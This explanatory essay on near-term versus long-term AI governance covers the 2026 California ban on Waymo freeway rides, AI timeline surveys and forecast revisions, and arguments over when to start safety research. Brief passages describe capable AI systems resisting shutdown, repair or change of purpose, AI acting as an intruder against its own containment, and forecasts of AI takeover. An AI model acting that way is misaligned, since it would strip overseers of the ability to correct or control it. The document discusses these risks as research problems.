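# Short and long horizons in AI governance: regulating present uses and preparing for human-level AI

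## The two horizons and what "near-term" and "long-term" mean

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, research and company practices that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Since the mid-2010s, people in the field have tended to divide its work into near-term and long-term. Near-term work concerns systems already in use, or likely to be within about ten years. Long-term work concerns far more capable systems, especially human-level AI, which could do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. When this division became common, people commonly guessed that human-level AI was about fifty years away.

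The standard example for the ten-year horizon is how to license driverless cars and police them on the road, and for the fifty-year horizon it is how to keep a human-level AI system under human direction.

### The ten-year question

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that similar incursions on May 18 had already led to restrictions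 and corrective work. Waymo responded that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, as reported in Paoletto's (2026) *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five markets that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, and the DMV has not set a date for a decision.

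The order followed fourteen years of rule-making, which the California State Assembly (2026) traces in *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. A 2012 law allowed self-driving cars onto public roads for testing. The DMV issued rules for tests with a driver on board in 2014, and for cars with nobody at the wheel in 2018. Under the 2018 rules, the department could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. When cars belonging to a rival firm, Cruise, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV therefore settled for a voluntary halving of Cruise's fleet. The April 2026 rules let it impose partial restrictions. It can cut the number of cars, shorten their hours, put a person back on board, or close off an area or a type of road, as the freeway ban does. Parts of the scheme remain unfinished.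 For instance, police can now write up a driverless car for a traffic offence, but the notice carries no fixed penalty.

Work of this kind yields permits, standards, reporting duties and rules on who pays when something goes wrong. Liability is harder to settle than it may look. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) suggests that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths on US roads, their manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits and get no credit for the lives saved.

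### The fifty-year question

Russell and colleagues divided their agenda into short-term and long-term priorities, and put the control of very capable systems on the long-term list. Almost any task requires a system to stay switched on, so a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to resist shutdown, repair or a change of purpose. A "corrigible" system does not resist these. Russell and colleagues proposed searching for utility functions (the formulas by which a system ranks outcomes) or decision procedures that would make a system corrigible. They also wanted methods for verifying a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot in any straightforward way prove that another system much like itself is reliable.

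Long-term research produces theories, design methods, test-beds and people trained to work on long-term problems, none of which a motor vehicle department could turn into a permit condition. Trained people were scarce for years. A profile of the field on the Effective Altruism Forum, *long term ai policy strategy research and implementation*, estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 researchers worked full-time on technical AI safety, and that only a handful of people worked on policy from a long-term perspective. It contrasted this with the significant amount of work already under way on nearer-term matters such as regulating self-driving cars.

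The physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with Tegmark and Russell in 2014, argued that what matters in the short term is who controls AI, and in the long term whether people can control it at all. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has since quoted their sentence making this distinction.

### Who asks which question, and where the numbers came from

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, names both groups, calling those who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI "presentists". Many are engineers who prefer systems they can build and test, and who fear that talk of AI in the distant future will damage the field's reputation. Others are scholars of AI's social effects, such as Kate Crawford, who was concerned about discrimination by algorithms already in use. Officials are receptive to both kinds of presentist,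 because voters and political leaders also tend to put near-term issues first.

"Futurists" want attention to go to AI that could transform the world. Some hope to build a machine with general intelligence. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them. Baum thinks this argument explains why the group attracts so many philosophers and cosmologists. Baum admits that the division is a generalisation, since some experts hold both views, and wrote the paper to reconcile the two sides.

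A ten-year horizon suits regulators because they can usually name the product, the firms that will sell it and the laws that already apply to it. Miles Brundage's 2017 *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, defines short-term policy even more narrowly, as the issues society is "grappling with today". Its first example is liability for driverless cars.

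Fifty years was a round figure for "within a lifetime, but not soon", and it had some support in surveys. In one survey discussed on the blog Slate Star Codex, AI researchers estimated when machines would manage various tasks. Their average answers ranged from three years, for beating people at the video game Angry Birds, to nearly fifty, for original high-level research in mathematics. Forecasts have since shortened from decades to years.

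Neither the ten-year nor the fifty-year figure was ever firm. Chris Urmson, a pioneer of driverless cars, once estimated that self-driving would take "30 to 50 years", which put the standard example of a ten-year problem nearer to the fifty-year mark. The roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed, and argued that human-level AI should not arrive before self-driving does, because a machine with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive. Waymo's driverless cars, however, now carry passengers in 15 metropolitan areas.

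### Four things the labels mix together

This sort of error is difficult to correct because people use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean at least four different things, not only dates. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) tries to separate these meanings.

| Dimension | What "near-term" tends to imply | What "long-term" tends to imply |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
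| Impacts | Effects on society now or very soon | Effects much further into the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Uncertain, speculative problems |
| Extremity | Effects at any scale | Effects that may be very large |

All four dimensions are matters of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone, for example, point to a neglected "medium term", which covers what a sector might look like in five to ten years if present trends continue. By that measure, the ten-year question is already a medium-term one. The dimensions are also linked, since studying the largest possible effects probably requires some speculation. Still, a question can be near-term on one dimension and long-term on another, and this happens often enough to cause trouble.

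Brundage's guide defined short-term issues by date, as those of today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. The two categories don't overlap only as long as advanced AI is far away. For someone who expects human-level AI in five years, the issues it raises are long-term by capability but near-term by date, and the older vocabulary has no good category for them.

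The mixture has also led people to argue past one another. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used survey data to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. He took this as evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk in advance, which a survey of dates could not settle.

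Some issues are overlooked entirely. Current systems can have very lasting effects, and Prunkl and Whittlestone give two possible examples: algorithms that entrench an inequality until it becomes hard to reverse, and data-hungry applications that slowly change people's expectations of privacy. People who watch for advanced AI may miss such issues because they involve today's technology, and people who focus on immediate harm may miss them because their worst effects are distant.

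Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. It is defined by its effects, while human-level AI is defined by its abilities. A set of narrow tools could in principle be transformative without matching people across the board, and a human-level system that cost too much to run might change very little for a time. Russell and colleagues described the long-term goal differently, as systems that learn with human-like breadth and surpass people in most cognitive tasks. That is stricter than human-level AI because machines must do better than people, but looser because they need to do so only in most tasks.

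### When a harm occurs and when work on it pays off

Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions describe issues but do not settle when work on an issue has to start or when it will be useful. Those questions require a few more terms.

A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the date at which a given level of AI arrives. Someone might put a 20 per cent chance on human-level AI before 2030, 50 per cent before 2040, and 10 per cent on "never". A single figure such as "fifty years" gives at most the middle of the distribution and leaves out how likely the early dates are.

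Preparation time is how long a protective measure takes to devise and put in place. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. Russell illustrates the difference in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, the lead time would be fifty years, but nobody could say beforehand how long a defence would take to build.

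The freeway order shows the same quantities on a smaller scale. The DMV issued the first draft of its new rules on August 30, 2024 and completed them on April 28, 2026, a preparation time of 20 months. With the rules in force, it issued the ban only six days after the Route 101 incident. Most of the work behind that quick response was therefore done more than six months before it was used. The incursions of May 18 were a warning of a possible crash in a work zone. If one had happened on November 5, the lead time would have been under six months, far too short to write the rules from scratch.

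A harm and the useful work on it can occur far apart in time, even when the problem is one everyone would call near-term. Research aimed at a distant system can also turn out to be useful immediately.

### A case that fits neither label: AI-assisted cyberattacks

In the 2017 80,000 Hours interview *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, the interviewer asked whether Brundage spent more time on short-term or longer-term risks. Brundage replied that the issues worth choosing were those that span different time horizons, and gave AI and security as an example. Early instances were already visible, such as the use of AI to detect cyber threats. Russell and colleagues had also put AI-assisted attacks on both their short-term and long-term lists.

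Intrusion into computer systems is a problem across the whole range of AI capability. Fairly simple tools can help an intruder, and a system that understands software better is likely to help more. At the highest levels of capability, the AI system itself may be the intruder. The long-term list therefore includes "containers", closed environments for systems whose behaviour nobody can yet vouch for, which must withstand attacks from inside as well as outside.

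The impacts vary just as widely in duration and severity. A break-in does immediate damage, while stolen medical records remain exposed for the patients' lifetimes. The severity of attacks ranges from emptying one person's bank account to causing conflict between states. Russell and colleagues already considered such conflict a plausible source of harm from near-future systems.

Certainty is more mixed. Security engineers understand well how a given intrusion works. Russell and colleagues called it unclear whether better AI will in the end favour attackers or defenders, although they leaned towards defenders on cryptographic grounds. So an official could consider the same subject certain enough to regulate this year but too speculative to forecast.

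The same research can be useful in both the near term and the long term. One of the agenda's examples is seL4, the core of an operating system that its developers have checked mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Software of that quality helps protect against ordinary intruders now, and it would also remove large classes of bugs from the foundations of a much more capable AI system, whenever one arrives. In both cases, the proof is only as good as the assumptions built into the specification.

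## Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

The evidence on when human-level AI will arrive consists of people's estimates. The largest set comes from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Forecasting panels, prediction websites and individual forecasters have produced others. Most of these estimates have moved earlier since 2022, some by decades, but they still differ widely.

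### The Grace surveys

In 2016 and 2022, Grace's team invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it widened the pool to six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 authors. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 of them answered, or 15 per cent of those with a working address. The team offered each respondent $50.

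Most respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. HLMI is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be better and cheaper. The remaining respondents, chosen at random, gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

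| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of automating every task | Even chance of automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The estimated date by which AI could do every task barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in about fifteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. For the 32 individual tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about AI as a whole more than about any individual task.

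The fourth survey went out in December 2024 and drew 1,580 respondents, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). AI Impacts did not release the results until September 2026, and by then at least one of the forecasts was out of date.

The survey's 15 per cent response rate could have biased its results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Grace's team tried to limit this by describing the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected HLMI sooner. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that, on this measure, a fuller sample would have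 given an earlier date.

### Why tasks and occupations are 69 years apart

In 2023, the forecast date for every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation consists largely of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too. The team assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the people answering them is unlikely to explain the gap.

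Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for every occupation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well choose a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

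The instructions also differed, since only the task question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People answering about occupations may therefore have allowed for wars or economic collapse, but this alone seems unlikely to have added 69 years. Respondents may also have thought of a job as more than its tasks.

The team also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At that rate, the median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years that the direct questions had given for every task than to the 93 years for every occupation. The calculation assumes a steady pace, although most respondents thought progress in their area had sped up.

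Others who repeat the result can easily lose its exact wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". That is much easier to achieve than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a reader who relied on this description would think researchers expected far less by 2047 than they did.

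### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities rather than a full timeline, and the form of the question affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Their median answer for 50 per cent was 20 years. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years. Their median answer was 30 per cent for 20 years and 50 per cent for 40 years.

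To combine these answers, Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve, a gamma distribution, gives a probability *Fᵢ(t)* that person *i* would assign to HLMI by year *t*. With *n* respondents, the team then averaged the curves:

*F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n*

The published date, 2047, is the year in which this average reaches 50 per cent. People often mistake it for the median researcher's forecast.

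In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices mattered. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. Errors like this badly distort some individual forecasts, but they mostly cancel out across the whole sample, and a more flexible curve made little difference to the combined result.

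The method of averaging matters more. Averaging the years does not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The median estimate of the time until there is an even chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem but gives a lot of influence to people who disagree with the majority. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5, 10 and 90 per cent. The mean is 35 per cent, which none of them believes, and the median is 10 per cent.

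At later dates the effect reverses, because a minority of doubtful forecasters lowers the mean. The chance of automating every occupation does not reach 80 per cent until 2843 under the published method.

Adamczewski took the median and treated the questions about tasks and occupations as being about the same event. This gave a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. The 50 per cent date is 26 years later than the well-known 2047 date, though both come from the same survey answers. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, and moderate confidence in combining the two questions.

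Researchers disagree widely, whatever method is used. On Adamczewski's figures, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent. Grace's team got a more precise average from its large 2023 sample, but the individual forecasts had not converged.

The surveys are more reliable as evidence of how forecasts changed. The team asked the same questions and processed the answers the same way in 2022 and 2023, so a bias in the method should affect both years about equally. Both forecast dates moved earlier, and researchers from the four added venues held similar views to those from the original two. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

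### Old forecasts and later events

The forecasts failed most strikingly in mathematics. In 2016, AI researchers thought AI was nearly fifty years away from doing original high-level mathematical research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median estimate for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was still about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000.

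AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results do not cover everything the researchers had in mind in 2016, because original research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking. But the 2024 estimate was about solving a problem mathematicians had already posed, and it now looks about 28 years too late.

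*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median answer was 60 per cent. A quarter of the panel said 30 per cent or less, and a quarter said 81 per cent or more. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members, put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

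Todd also checked forecasts in other areas. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent in September. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and that almost everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred.

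Earlier forecasts did not all err in that direction. Grace's team repeated questions about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023, and the later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. They also gave later dates for the occupations of truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson. Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better than those about mathematics, since Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none.

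Predicting the next year of AI progress accurately does not show that someone is right about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted progress in 2025 about equally well. Someone can expect AI to do very well on benchmarks and still think the scores are little evidence of how close it is to doing everything people do. For the same reason, the failed mathematics forecast does not show that 2047 is too late by a similar margin. Mathematics may suit AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, while much other work has no comparable test.

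### What "long" means now

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for roughly human-level AI, fell within five years from about 50 years away to about 5. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, cites this drop and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that, before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away and that preparation should therefore start. People with "long" timelines saw no sign of it arriving within 30 years. Now many who argue for long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

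Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a shorter timeline. He said in early 2025 that AI as capable as a country of geniuses might exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030.

Most experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of the panel conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This is a much lower bar than HLMI in that it excludes physical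 work and allows the higher cost.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century, the experts' forecast reaches an even chance somewhere between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.8). This is approximate, because medians from two separate questions do not combine exactly.

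The median expert on the panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model nearly reached that level while the survey was still open. On May 8, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for the model.

Forecasts also vary with where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at the largest AI companies and some at universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI would soon improve itself explosively. People at the companies see unreleased systems and may know more, but they also have an incentive to believe in what they are building.

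### Ord's case for a broad timeline

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, argues that a sensible person should have a broad timeline, one that gives real weight to dates from next year to many decades away. Ord thinks it is a mistake to ask whether timelines are short or long.

One reason to keep a wide range of dates is that well-informed people with different kinds of expertise have reached very different conclusions, and nobody can judge all their evidence. To settle on a narrow range, you would have to be nearly sure that most of them were wrong.

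Ord also points out that many of the best-known forecasters are much less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, is a leading advocate of short timelines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman in 2027. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The authors have since added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median dates were later.

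The table sets Kokotajlo's timeline, as it stood in March 2026, beside Ord's own.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Transformative AI: able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 80 per cent interval | 2027 to after 2050 | 3 to 100 years away |

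Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, but gave only a 27 per cent chance of it arriving by then. This can happen when the early dates are bunched together and the later ones are spread over decades. The median was four years away, but "four years" would be a poor summary of the forecast. Most people would take it to mean three to five years, while Kokotajlo thought there was a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 25.

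Ord thinks this explains part of the public argument about timelines. One person says that AI could transform the world within three years, and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on Ord's timeline. The first person emphasises an early date because it would matter so much, and the second describes what is most probable.

A broad timeline also gives some weight to the old fifty-year horizon. Few forecasters now treat fifty years as their best guess, but Ord's interval extends well beyond it, and the median expert on the institute's panel gives a one in five chance that AGI will not arrive before 2100. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is nearly here, so he wants people to divide their effort between preparing for early and late arrival.

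### The revisions of autumn 2026

Kokotajlo's timeline has moved in both directions. A few years ago, his median date for AI that could replace people in 99 per cent of remote jobs was 2027, but it then moved later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace of progress to about 75 per cent in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly more by August.

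The next change was much larger. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November.

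All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo gave only about a 10 per cent chance of roughly the same outcome by 2027. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

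The group extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line and forecast a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending developers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. Several of these results draw on figures from one company, so they are less independent than they look. The group also published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not work out why its earlier model had been wrong.

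Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other forecasters who revised their views after the METR report. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, whose median forecast for AI that learns on the job as well as a person had been 2032, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their timelines too quickly. Tadepalli had earlier written an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, and still accepts that AI research has accelerated. But METR studied how far AI is automating AI research, which takes place on computers, where systems can run many experiments. Tadepalli objects that becoming better than experts at everything else might require data from other fields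 that faster AI research does not supply. Lifland and colleagues' model treats the move from superhuman AI researcher to superhuman expert in everything as one more research milestone. People with long timelines mostly dispute that assumption, and METR's report contains no evidence about it.

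## The arguments for starting safety research early and for waiting

People who expect human-level AI can still disagree about when to start preparing for it. In the mid-2010s, several leading AI researchers accepted that machines might one day match people, but thought it was a mistake to work on the dangers yet. Much of the field agreed. In the 2016 survey by Grace's team, as Slate Star Codex reported, 41 per cent of researchers called work on the problem less valuable than other work in AI, and another 22 per cent much less valuable.

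### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of the objection. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview in Splinter, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, but nobody can do anything useful about it today. Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had already processed almost all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

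Rodney Brooks had made a similar case in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers alone did not solve the problem, because people first had to work out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks expected AI capable of deliberate malice to be much harder, and probably centuries away. Five years later, *AGI Has Been Delayed* gave 2300 as Brooks's preferred date for human-level AI. Brooks argued that people will have to rebuild much of their world before then, so they can say nothing sensible today about what such AI might promise or threaten.

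Oren Etzioni relied on a one-question survey about when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows of an AI researchers' association whom he contacted responded. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Inverse reported that Etzioni thought superintelligence was reasonable to consider over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent.

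These objections rest on three premises:

- Human-level AI is a long way off.
- Safety research done now will be misdirected, because nobody knows how such systems will work.
- The people and money would do more good elsewhere.

If all three are true, waiting does almost no harm, because people who start later will still have time and will know what kind of system they have to make safe. The argument holds even if advanced AI is dangerous.

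The history of AI partly supports the worry about misdirected research. Brooks described Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades writing millions of logical sentences to give a computer common sense. Someone who had spent those years studying how to make such a system safe would have learned little that applies to today's neural networks.

Ng was more worried about machines displacing workers, and Brooks about climate change, plastic in the oceans and ageing populations. But safety research took very few people away from other work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers working on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many by 2025. Moving 100 computer scientists to other work would have made little difference to climate change. It is harder to measure how much public attention,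 if any, safety research drew away from other problems.

### The exchange over Etzioni's survey

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Russell objected to how Etzioni had used the survey answers. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who chose a later date saw no threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him among the experts who saw no threat, although he was one of the best-known people worried about AI.

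Nick Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was criticising, had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, which Etzioni had not asked about. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom also thought the dates predicted in such surveys were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

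They also warned about confident predictions that something is far away. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. One mistake proves little, and Brooks cited evidence of errors in the other direction. An analysis of 95 predictions about human-level AI made since 1950 found that they tended to put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. But Brooks concluded from this that the timescale was "a completely open question". That leaves open an early arrival, which is hard to square with telling people not to worry for a few hundred years.

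Etzioni replied on November 2, 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that people should judge the risk using data, and wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences. Forecasts have since shifted strongly away from the premise that advanced AI is far off.

### Preparation time and the latest safe start

In 2019, Russell made a more general reply to Ng that does not depend on human-level AI being close. He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, for example, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence.

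Suppose human-level AI is *T* years away and preparation takes *P* years. If work starts *s* years from now, it will finish in time only if

*s + P ≤ T*, or equivalently *s ≤ T − P*.

The latest safe time to start is therefore *T − P* years from now, where *T* is the number of years until human-level AI and *P* is the number of years preparation takes. If AI is 50 years away and preparation takes 10, people can wait 40 years. If preparation takes 60 years, they are already 10 years late, so knowing that AI is 50 years away isn't enough to decide whether to wait.

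Neither the time until human-level AI arrives nor the time needed to prepare for it is known, and this makes waiting riskier. The three cases below are invented and have the same average times. In the first, human-level AI will certainly arrive in 30 years and preparation will certainly take 10. In the second, preparation still takes 10 years, but arrival is equally likely to be 10, 30 or 50 years away. In the third, arrival is just as uncertain, and preparation is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 15 years.

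| Work starts | Both known | Arrival uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 20 years | 100% | 67% | 56% |
| In 15 years | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Now | 100% | 100% | 89% |

The percentages are the chance of finishing preparation in time. If we know when AI will arrive and how long preparation will take, we can wait 20 years and still be certain to finish in time. If both are uncertain, waiting 20 years fails in four of the nine equally likely combinations, and even starting today fails in one, where AI arrives in 10 years and preparation takes 15.

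Uncertainty favours starting early when finishing late is much worse than finishing early, as Russell believes it would be with superhuman AI. Someone who would accept an even chance of success, however, could wait 20 years in all three cases.

The inequality doesn't refute Ng either. If human-level AI really were 300 years away, a century of preparation would still leave 200 years to spare. But Ng's conclusion depends on being almost certain that the date is distant, and few people can now claim that. In March 2026, Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. On that estimate, a safeguard that takes five years to prepare has about a 20 per cent chance of being late even if work begins immediately. Ord compares officials who plan only for the later dates to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries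 on as if it won't.

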